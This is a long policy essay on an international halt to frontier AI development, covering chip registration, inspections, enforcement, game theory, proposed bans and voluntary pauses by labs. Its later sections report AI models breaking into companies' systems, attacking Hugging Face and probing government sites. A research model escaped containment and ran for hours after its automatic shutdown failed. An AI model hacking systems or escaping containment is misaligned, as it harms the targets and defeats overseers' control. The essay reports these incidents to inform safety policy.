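Governments can't enforce these limits unless they know where the chips are. They would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had watched someone destroy it. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely.

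Scher and colleagues calculate how fast clusters of different sizes could train a model, and suggest when governments should have each size under watch.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
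| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The targets roughly match the time each cluster would need to reach the banned scale, except for the largest clusters. One of these could reach it within hours, so inspectors would have to be in place before the agreement began. The schedule also conflicts with the draft's own 120-day deadline for every covered cluster.

Large clusters should be fairly easy to find. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 chips. Below that, governments would depend on sales records, interviews, whistleblowers and sting operations, and clusters of under 100 chips might be very hard to find.

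New chips would be easier to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine the factories need. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to its data centre.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could limit the speed of a data centre's internal network. They could also measure its power use and rerun samples of the work its operator had declared. Chips that could report reliably on their own use might take two to five years to develop. Until then, the draft relies on people and cameras in the building. Where these could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

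### Limits on research

Better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. A single invention can reduce it by more than that. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. A ban that covered only large training runs would therefore become weaker every year.

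The draft would restrict research on more powerful general-purpose training methods, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to monitor. No one could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

Scher and colleagues think governments could police this because few people do such work. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Anyone who exposed a secret project could claim asylum abroad.

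The closest American precedent for a ban on teaching and publishing computer science is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out. The courts have never settled whether that rule is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but later dropped the case. A computer science ban would almost certainly reopen the question.

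### Inspections, force and withdrawal

A country that suspected another of hiding a project could ask for a surprise inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the council would decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors. This is a serious weakness because these two governments have the most reason to distrust each other.

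The proposal by Scher and colleagues partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China rely on their own intelligence services and giving them everything the technical body learns. If China refused to let a building be inspected, American officials would probably become more suspicious, but they still wouldn't know what was inside.

The draft calls first for sanctions and visa bans against violators. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project by hacking, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, even in a country that had never signed. Other members would promise not to retaliate, provided the attack was proportionate and stopped once the threat had gone. Scher and colleagues point to Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In both cases, strong states attacked a weaker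 one. Similar attacks on the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers.

Members could withdraw with 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends for such an agreement. A departing country would have to send its large chip clusters and chip-making machines abroad or destroy them, and could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence. A small country might comply, but it is hard to imagine a great power dismantling its computing industry because an agreement it was leaving required it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

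### A claim about 2025

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues called their plan technically sufficient but warned that progress in AI could undermine it. They estimated that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, if someone with 16 unregistered H100s needed two years to train a model in 2025, they would need about eight months to train an equally capable one in 2026 and under three months in 2027. Governments could lower the limits to compensate, but would then have to find smaller clusters.

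The draft also assumes that models already in use can't do much to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues thought this was true in August 2025, but warned that if it changed, a halt would be harder to enforce because inspectors would have to monitor what existing models were doing as well as whether anyone was training new ones. By May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, though people still decided what research to do. The claim of technical sufficiency is therefore weaker than when Scher and colleagues made it. An agreement signed in 2027 would probably need to control the use of existing models much more tightly than the draft does.

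### Hidden projects and stockpiled chips

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Carlsmith writes that one of his biggest doubts about an international halt concerns improvements in algorithms. If the leading project stopped and a secret one with a tenth of its computing power kept improving its methods at the recent rate, the secret project could catch up in a little over two years. With a hundredth of the leader's computing power, it would need about four and a half years.

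Enough chips may already be unaccounted for to make this a real concern. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Based on the figures in the table, a government that hid only 1,000 H100s would need about 3.2 years to carry out 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier developer. If its training methods became three times as efficient each year, it could train an equally capable model in 13 months by starting after one year of progress, or in just over four months by starting after two.

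Such a project would first have to catch up with models that companies had already built, which would give other countries some time to find it. Progress would probably be slower too, because researchers need computing power for experiments and the halt would take most of it away. But a project that began with a stolen frontier model would have much less catching up to do.

Governments have hidden larger programmes than a secret AI project. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme while belonging to a convention that banned it. It could do so because the convention had no effective means of verification. Inspectors can count data centres, but they would find little trace of a small group of researchers using ordinary computers. He thinks the surveillance needed to rule out such groups everywhere would itself be frightening, much more so than tracking chips.

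Carlsmith still thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years and possibly a good deal longer, that nobody was building AI able to end the world. He regards those years as the most valuable for alignment research. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, and Carlsmith's doubts about algorithms are a much bigger problem for a halt that long.

The stock of chips is also a danger, even if nobody cheats. The draft allows factories to go on making AI chips, so a country that abandoned the agreement could switch a large and growing supply from running old models to training new ones. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down the chip industry instead. A country that wanted to resume might then need a decade or more to rebuild it, giving others ample time to respond, but people would lose most of the benefits of existing AI. They chose to allow production,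 with an optional yearly cap. This choice makes the agreement easier to accept but more dangerous if it collapses, and without the cap that danger would grow every year the halt lasted.

### Whether states face a prisoner's dilemma

Carlsmith thinks it may be too pessimistic to see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Many people see it that way and so expect states to cheat. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%, and the resulting world is somewhere between one your country dominates and one its rival dominates.

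If the rival is racing, your country has good reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and your country may prefer to hold back as well. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each will settle for a hare if he expects the others to desert. Racing and restraint are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

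Whether a country is in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much it fears its rival's victory. Let *w* be the value it places on a world that its rival dominates, where extinction is 0 and its own dominance is 1. Suppose also that if both race, each is equally likely to win, and that if both hold back, the resulting world is worth the average of 1 and *w*. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 0.5, while joining it in restraint is worth

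0.9 × (1 + *w*) / 2.

If *w* is more than about 0.11, the country should hold back when it is confident enough that its rival is doing the same. At lower values, it is in a prisoner's dilemma because it regards its rival's victory as nearly as bad as extinction.

| Value of a world the rival dominates (*w*) | Confidence needed that the rival is holding back |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | No level is enough |
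| 0.2 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 23% |

On these numbers, a country that moderately feared its rival could join a halt even if it thought the rival was about as likely to cheat as not, so inspections would not need to be perfect. But a country that greatly feared its rival would need good verification, and the United States and China may well fear each other that much.

The example also assumes both governments believe the danger is very large. Suppose instead that a government puts the risk of extinction at 5% if it races and 1% if neither country does. It would race against a restrained rival unless *w* were above 0.92, which would mean it hardly minded who won. Carlsmith accepts Karnofsky's point that those who don't believe in the danger may race whatever others do. Better inspections would do little to change such a government's choice, because it would first have to be persuaded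 that the danger is real.

He is most worried about people who assume that the other side will cheat, because in a stag hunt that assumption can be self-fulfilling. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* similarly complains that people who thought they might build a machine able to remake the world dismissed coordination as too ambitious to consider.

### When only some countries stop

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably reach the same point within a couple of years.

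A partial halt could also leave the countries that observed it worse off. Carlsmith worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states, which might then use AI to gain lasting military and economic dominance. He thinks people concerned with AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. An agreement that stopped progress in every country would preserve the lead in principle, but a long pause gives countries that are behind time to catch up, and inspections could reveal the leader's methods to them. Scher and colleagues list losing the American lead as a drawback of their own plan.

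Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within a country. A government can forbid its companies to train a dangerous system, and most people obey laws that the authorities seriously try to enforce. A domestic regulator can also read one company's secrets without passing them to another. Rival powers have no regulator that they both trust in this way. National laws could therefore end the race between Anthropic and OpenAI without changing the one between the United States and China.

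### Power and delay

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system for concentrating chips, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. They argue that racing is worse, because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence if its makers managed to align it.

That comparison is fair if a company would otherwise succeed, but MIRI thinks the company would almost certainly fail and kill everyone, including the people in charge. The reply therefore works best for readers more optimistic about alignment than MIRI. A better defence is that the council could forbid AI without having a powerful AI of its own. Carlsmith compares domestic regulation to America's aviation authority, which certifies aircraft without building any. He fears an international halt would drift towards something more dangerous, such as a single joint project or one country enforcing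 the rules through AI-powered military supremacy.

Delay also does harm if safe superintelligence would prevent disease and other disasters. Carlsmith discusses an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that counts only the interests of people alive today. On that basis, Bostrom generally favours a slowdown of a few years at most, because people keep dying during the delay. In this analysis, even a 99% risk from superintelligence would not by itself justify a long delay, because the case for waiting depends on how quickly it reduces the risk.

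Carlsmith puts the ordinary chance of dying at about 0.75% a year, averaged over everyone alive, and the chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1% a year. Suppose a ten-year halt would cut the risk from superintelligence from 10% to 5%. About 7% of the people now alive would die during the halt. If superintelligence could have saved them all, people now alive would, as a group, lose slightly more than they gained. Humanity as a whole would gain, because the halt would remove five percentage points of risk from AI and add only about one point of other existential risk. If the halt cut the risk from 50% to 25%, both people now alive and humanity as a whole would clearly gain.

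The objection from delay is therefore strong mainly against a long halt whose supporters ignore future generations or expect little progress in safety. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight and thinks a well-coordinated world would wait several years. But because waiting is dangerous too, he criticises advocates who would halt for a 1% risk or refuse to resume without something close to proof.

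### How the halt would end

The draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once alignment researchers had succeeded at related problems for years and agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also want strong controls on misuse, and might want a single, globally monitored project to build the superintelligence. They might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues leave these conditions open to debate and provide only for a review conference every three years.

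The council could lift the restrictions only by consensus. If the United States thought alignment had been solved and China didn't, the halt would continue, and the United States could resume development only by withdrawing. This protects against haste, but it could tempt a frustrated government to cheat.

Carlsmith thinks that plans with no serious route to resuming development are less likely to win support. He would prefer a regime that let developers take each new step once they had shown it to be safe, while still restricting the one after. Whoever judged whether a new system was safe would need to see how its makers had built it. American officials would expect anything they showed to a body with Chinese staff to reach Beijing, perhaps for use in a secret project.

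The draft mostly avoids this problem while the halt lasts. Inspectors from both countries would examine the code and data only of models that were well below the frontier and used approved methods, so they would learn few valuable secrets. The problem would return as soon as anyone wanted to build something more powerful. Governments could then share everything, which would cancel the leader's advantage, or try to develop ways of checking a system without revealing its design, but neither solution is ready.

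The length of a halt also limits what people could use it for. Carlsmith expects the human enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend to take more than a decade if it is biological, because researchers must develop it, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the work. A halt that is reliable for only a few years would probably fail before the enhanced people finished. Carlsmith would use the time for alignment research, much of it done by AI, which means letting researchers work with fairly capable models. Scher and colleagues think such research might succeed if companies were far more careful, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

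### Two bills to ban superintelligence

Ten months after MIRI conceded that governments didn't yet want its agreement, legislators in two countries proposed to ban superintelligence.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American bill on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Companies that broke the law could face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also require the United States to seek a worldwide ban. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

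The bill's definition covers any AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI might do* (2026) objects that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection has some force, since by late 2026 people could reasonably disagree about whether the best models met the first half of the definition. MIRI's draft avoids most such disputes by limiting computing power, which inspectors can measure, though its limits may also ban harmless systems.

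In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September that would make developing superintelligence a crime and oblige the government to seek a global ban. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI as ‘toolkit’ developed to support AI*, the campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill. Its definition of superintelligence covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the authorities. That is closer to what MIRI fears, but harder to test before somebody has built the system.

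More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support the bill and to pursue a treaty while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government declined, and private members' bills very rarely become law without its support. However, the government was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI but is 'exploring' targeted* (Figueiredo, 2026). Sobel has also joined over 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

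In a commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute, a supporter of prohibition argued that all governments should be able to agree to ban superintelligence, because none gains from a technology that nobody can control. That follows if governments believe superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but a government that expects to control it has an obvious interest in building it first.

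### Regulation and diplomacy short of a ban

Congress also has three less sweeping proposals before it, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
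| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for unintended harm to others; the government could limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a legal means of slowing or stopping development, although most of its measures would take 18 months to begin. The MONITOR Act would control releases, so it would do little about a system that becomes dangerous during training or testing. None of the three would halt development by default.

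A halt also needs China's participation. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. The American treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

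On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

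### How attainable a halt looks

Scher and colleagues propose reaching their agreement in stages, against which these events can be measured. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration, limit AI-driven cyberattacks and begin to track chips. They would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and warn each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after taking these steps.

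By early December 2026 the two governments had completed parts of the first two stages. They had a dialogue, an incident channel and a verbal agreement on guardrails. A halt would still require several difficult agreements, since the reported results of their summits included no shared register of chips, no advance notice of training runs and no limit on those runs.

Legislators had sponsored the bans, but no government had backed them. The proposal with a Republican backer would regulate frontier AI without stopping it. Like the employees' statement in July, this suggests that the tools for a slowdown are easier to obtain than a halt.

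There is less evidence on whether campaigning works. ControlAI wrote a bill that reached Parliament and helped to win over dozens of its members, so a small organisation can put a ban on the agenda. But both bills followed a summer in which AI models broke into real companies' systems, and those incidents may have done more to advance them than any campaign. Campaigners could plausibly raise the chance of a lasting halt by one in 800, which was enough in the pessimistic version of the earlier calculation. The optimistic version required an increase of one in ten, and nothing in 2026 suggests an effect of that size.

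Political will can also change much faster than the bills' prospects suggest. Carlsmith points out that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War once they took the threat seriously, and he expects attitudes to AI to shift as it begins to transform people's lives. No one knows whether China's leaders would accept inspections in return for American restraint, because neither government has publicly made such an offer.

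## Whether an inadequate developer should stop on its own

By December 2026 no government was close to imposing a halt, so a developer that knows it is inadequate has to decide whether to stop on its own. MIRI expects that if one company quits, another will take its place, and Karnofsky expects Anthropic's rivals to celebrate if it leaves the race. Some people think a frontier company should stop anyway.

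### The case for closing

A writer on an effective altruism forum argues that some frontier AI company, no matter which, should shut down and announce that nobody knows how to make its technology safe and that it doesn't want to be responsible for killing everyone. Politicians can dismiss warnings from a company that keeps selling AI, but would find it harder to ignore one that gave up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The writer notes that at least three AI companies have said they might prefer to slow down but that others would carry on recklessly. If one of them stopped, the others would have some evidence that coordination is possible.

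The writer doubts that a closure would by itself produce good regulation or a general slowdown, and claims only that it is better than racing while doing some safety research on the side. If competition prevents companies from slowing down now, the writer sees no reason to expect them to do so later.

Closing the most careful company would end its safety research. The writer thinks this research does little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but also suggests a less drastic plan, in which the company would stop building more capable models and spend its remaining money on safety research and coordination. Its researchers could study existing models and make deals with other companies for access to new ones. Anthropic, however, was founded on the view that safety research needs frontier models. The deals might be hard to get, because a rival has little reason to share its newest model with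 an organisation that publicly calls such models lethal.

The writer believes Anthropic could legally close because it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit. Its investors might still try to stop it. A reader of Carlsmith's post pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled three of the five board seats in November 2024, so investors could not dismiss Amodei without first using their power to change the trust.

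Soares, by contrast, wanted companies to stop in order to delay AGI. According to a summary of his views written before MIRI began campaigning for a halt, he thought DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic should pause their work on more capable AI, or at least stop publishing it. He thought each company would do some good this way even if the others carried on. He didn't think alignment researchers lacked capable models to study, because their understanding of existing models already lagged far behind what those models could do.

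A delay can be valuable even if, as MIRI claims, somebody else would eventually build the fatal system. But how much delay one company causes by leaving depends on its lead. A developer a year ahead could delay the frontier by up to a year by leaving. In November 2026 OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's best public model within days, so if either had left, the frontier would have moved back very little. Any delay would have come mostly from weaker competition and the loss of that company's future discoveries.

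### Rivals who would race regardless

In a footnote to his post about joining Anthropic, Carlsmith considers a more abstract argument for stopping. Some decision theorists think that even in a prisoner's dilemma, a player should cooperate if the others reason in much the same way, because they will probably reach the same decision. By this logic, Anthropic should follow the policy it wants every developer to follow, and stop.

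Carlsmith rejects this conclusion because some current and potential developers profess beliefs and intentions that suggest they would go ahead whatever anyone else did. Their choices don't mirror Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't assume that if it holds back, they will too. Some theories might imply that Anthropic should act on the policy these developers would choose if they were wiser, but he finds that approach less natural.

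His argument is strongest if the determined racers are close to the frontier. But if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reasoned alike and everyone else was a year behind, their shared restraint could gain a year even if the rest carried on. In one forum exchange, a critic guessed that if Anthropic had really tried, it would have had a 10% chance of meaningful coordination with OpenAI and Google, and suggested that it hire professional negotiators. Another participant put the chance at 1–2%, citing commercial pressure and antitrust law. The heads of all three companies endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, so the lower estimate now looks too pessimistic about whether companies will publicly support restraint, though it may still be right about whether they will act on it. A company that stops alone avoids most of the antitrust problem, because it makes no agreement with its competitors.

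Carlsmith also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should "basically just unilaterally drop out of the race". It could then turn entirely to advocacy, or to alignment research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out despite commercial pressure to continue. A reader asked him what conditions would justify dropping out, and his post doesn't specify any. The forum writer asks the same question of everyone who says a careful company should stop, but not yet. Without conditions that outsiders can check, a company can always say the time hasn't come.

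### What a closure would have to achieve

The earlier illustrative numbers show roughly when closing would be worthwhile. In that example, the most careful developer has a 25% chance of building AGI first. If it closes, a rival will be first unless governments impose a halt.

| | Pessimistic case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Survival if the careful developer carries on | 1.25% | 65% |
| Survival if it closes and no halt follows | 1% | 60% |
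| Survival if its closure leads to a lasting halt | 85% | 85% |
| Chance of causing a halt at which closing breaks even | 0.3% | 20% |

In the pessimistic case, the developer should close if closing has even a one in 300 chance of shocking governments into a halt. In the optimistic case, the chance has to be at least one in five. People who share MIRI's pessimism should therefore welcome a closure even though they doubt it would work. The forum writer says only that a closure probably wouldn't be enough by itself, and doesn't estimate its chance of success.

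These numbers depend on the developer being more careful than its rivals. In the extended race model, a careful team that joins two racers barely changes the chance of disaster. But if the team lowers its standards to keep up, that chance rises from about 50% to 67%, and it would fall again if the team left.

The model leaves out the possibility that rivals might copy the developer's precautions, or might get its staff and chips if it stopped. Still, it suggests that a developer should stop when it can stay near the frontier only by giving up the precautions that justified its being there. An outsider would be a better judge of when that has happened, because the developer's own managers may be slow to notice.

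### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in 2026 and shelved a finished model. None of this was a permanent stop, but it provides some evidence about what a developer loses by holding back voluntarily and whether rivals follow.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gives two causes for the first pause. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and an unreleased model called Astra appeared to be approaching or passing the "critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then restarted these jobs as it secured them. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two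 weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued.

OpenAI isolated its research jobs more strictly and greatly expanded its automated monitoring. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. That is a substantial added cost for safety, and rivals were not rushing to take it on. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic had argued days earlier that its safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

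Outsiders had no way to check OpenAI's account. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, describes online commenters who suspected that companies might start to blame safety for training runs that had gone badly. Liu also notes that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic. A company in that position has a reason to hide a failed training run, but also more to lose from a real delay. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that a lab should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard instead of stopping for a fixed time.

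OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September a research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted a chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) adds that ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers stayed open.

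OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned a new one with more alignment work. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its frontier training had no live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the system works as described, 35 seconds is a large improvement on two and a half hours, and OpenAI did not need an agreement with its competitors to achieve it.

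OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed its best public model by weeks.

Together the two pauses lasted about 20 days. Even if they had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, the company would have lost less than one point on Epoch AI's index at the recent rate of improvement, and by mid-November it had roughly tied for first place. A leading developer can evidently pause for a few weeks without falling far behind, so competition isn't a reasonable excuse for refusing a pause that short. OpenAI's experience is little evidence of what would happen in a pause of a year, though.

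There is no good evidence that rivals slowed down because OpenAI did. Beijing Business Today reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, but in response to break-ins by its own models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI expects to pause again and has since argued for shared rules. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it says that pausing alone put it at a competitive disadvantage.

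These pauses are a weak test of the forum writer's argument, because OpenAI said it would resume. Governments and rivals had no reason to think it was giving anything up permanently.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

An employee can also stop on their own. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic over the previous three years, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him accusing the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

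His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at the company, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" about how seriously the staff take the danger (Fortune, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet. Carlsmith had written much the same before he joined the company, but far fewer people noticed.

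Sceptics often dismiss such warnings as advertising for a powerful product. Coxon was hard to dismiss this way because he left before any of his shares vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Employees had to stay six months to receive any, and he left after four. His short stay also means he saw less of Anthropic than longer-serving employees did.

Senator Sanders cited the warning the next day and said he would soon introduce his bill to ban superintelligence, which he did two weeks later. Amodei published his call for a slowdown within about a week of the resignation. Both may already have been preparing to act, since models had been breaking into real systems all summer and Sanders had long criticized the industry.

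The response still makes the forum writer's prediction more plausible. If one researcher could reach 100 million people by giving up four months' progress towards his shares, the closure of a company worth more than a trillion dollars would surely get the world's attention. A commenter on the forum post thought only OpenAI or Anthropic could have this effect, because people would assume a weaker company was making excuses for losing money. But attention doesn't guarantee a halt, as Trump ruled out a slowdown less than three weeks after Coxon's posts.

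### Whether the two strategies obstruct each other

Supporters of careful developers complain that campaigners attack the companies most likely to listen. One forum commenter said that people who expect doom had not explained how a slowdown at Anthropic would lead to a global stop, and accused them of "sabotaging one of our best bets" for the case in which they are wrong. Another compared the campaigners to the anti-nuclear movement, which in his view failed to abolish nuclear weapons but blocked many useful power stations because those were easier to stop. A critic replied that the world now has about a sixth as many nuclear weapons as in 1986, though he attributed most of the reduction to the collapse of the Soviet Union.

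The complaint is fair when campaigners ask only the most careful company to stop, because that may let less careful developers take the lead. It has little force against a campaign for a law that would bind every developer. Campaigners don't always distinguish between these demands. One person who met organisers from the protest group PauseAI found that they wanted governments to enforce a slowdown on all developers, while another critic described the group as asking relatively responsible companies to pause alone.

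Some campaigners complain that careful companies make the AGI race seem respectable. One advocate of a moratorium called this "existential safety washing" and wanted MIRI to appeal directly to the public. Others think people should judge a lab mainly by its lobbying, because a company that helps pass a binding law can do more good than one that improves only its own conduct. A commenter who took this view was disappointed that Anthropic wasn't pressing governments urgently about extinction, but thought it seemed friendlier to regulation than other labs. By this standard, protests against a careful company make sense when it lobbies against rules that would also bind its rivals.

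The two strategies compete for some people more than for others. An engineer who knows how to test frontier models may have little useful to do in a campaign for a global halt, but a gifted writer or lobbyist could help with either strategy. Carlsmith is in the second group, which is why one reader wanted him to promote a treaty instead.

Money can also discourage people from speaking. Employees who own shares in an AI company would lose money from the halt that some of them say they want. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall. People outside the companies depend on funders, though the advocate who complained of safety washing said he could offend people because he didn't need anybody's money.

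Worried employees who leave AI companies and those who stay often help each other in public debate. Sanders based his response to Coxon on the fact that the people building AI admit it could threaten humanity's future. Politicians could dismiss later warnings as coming from outsiders if every worried employee left, and sceptics could keep calling the warnings a sales pitch if none did. Coxon gave up something valuable, and Hubinger confirmed part of what Coxon said from inside the company, so the warning was more convincing than it would have been from either man alone.

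This works only if people inside can speak freely. Anthropic once had secret non-disparagement agreements, but it has stopped using and enforcing them. Before joining, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he would need its approval to publish about his work there, but could otherwise write about AI as long as he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He still expects informal pressure, and says that if he can't write publicly as much as he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.
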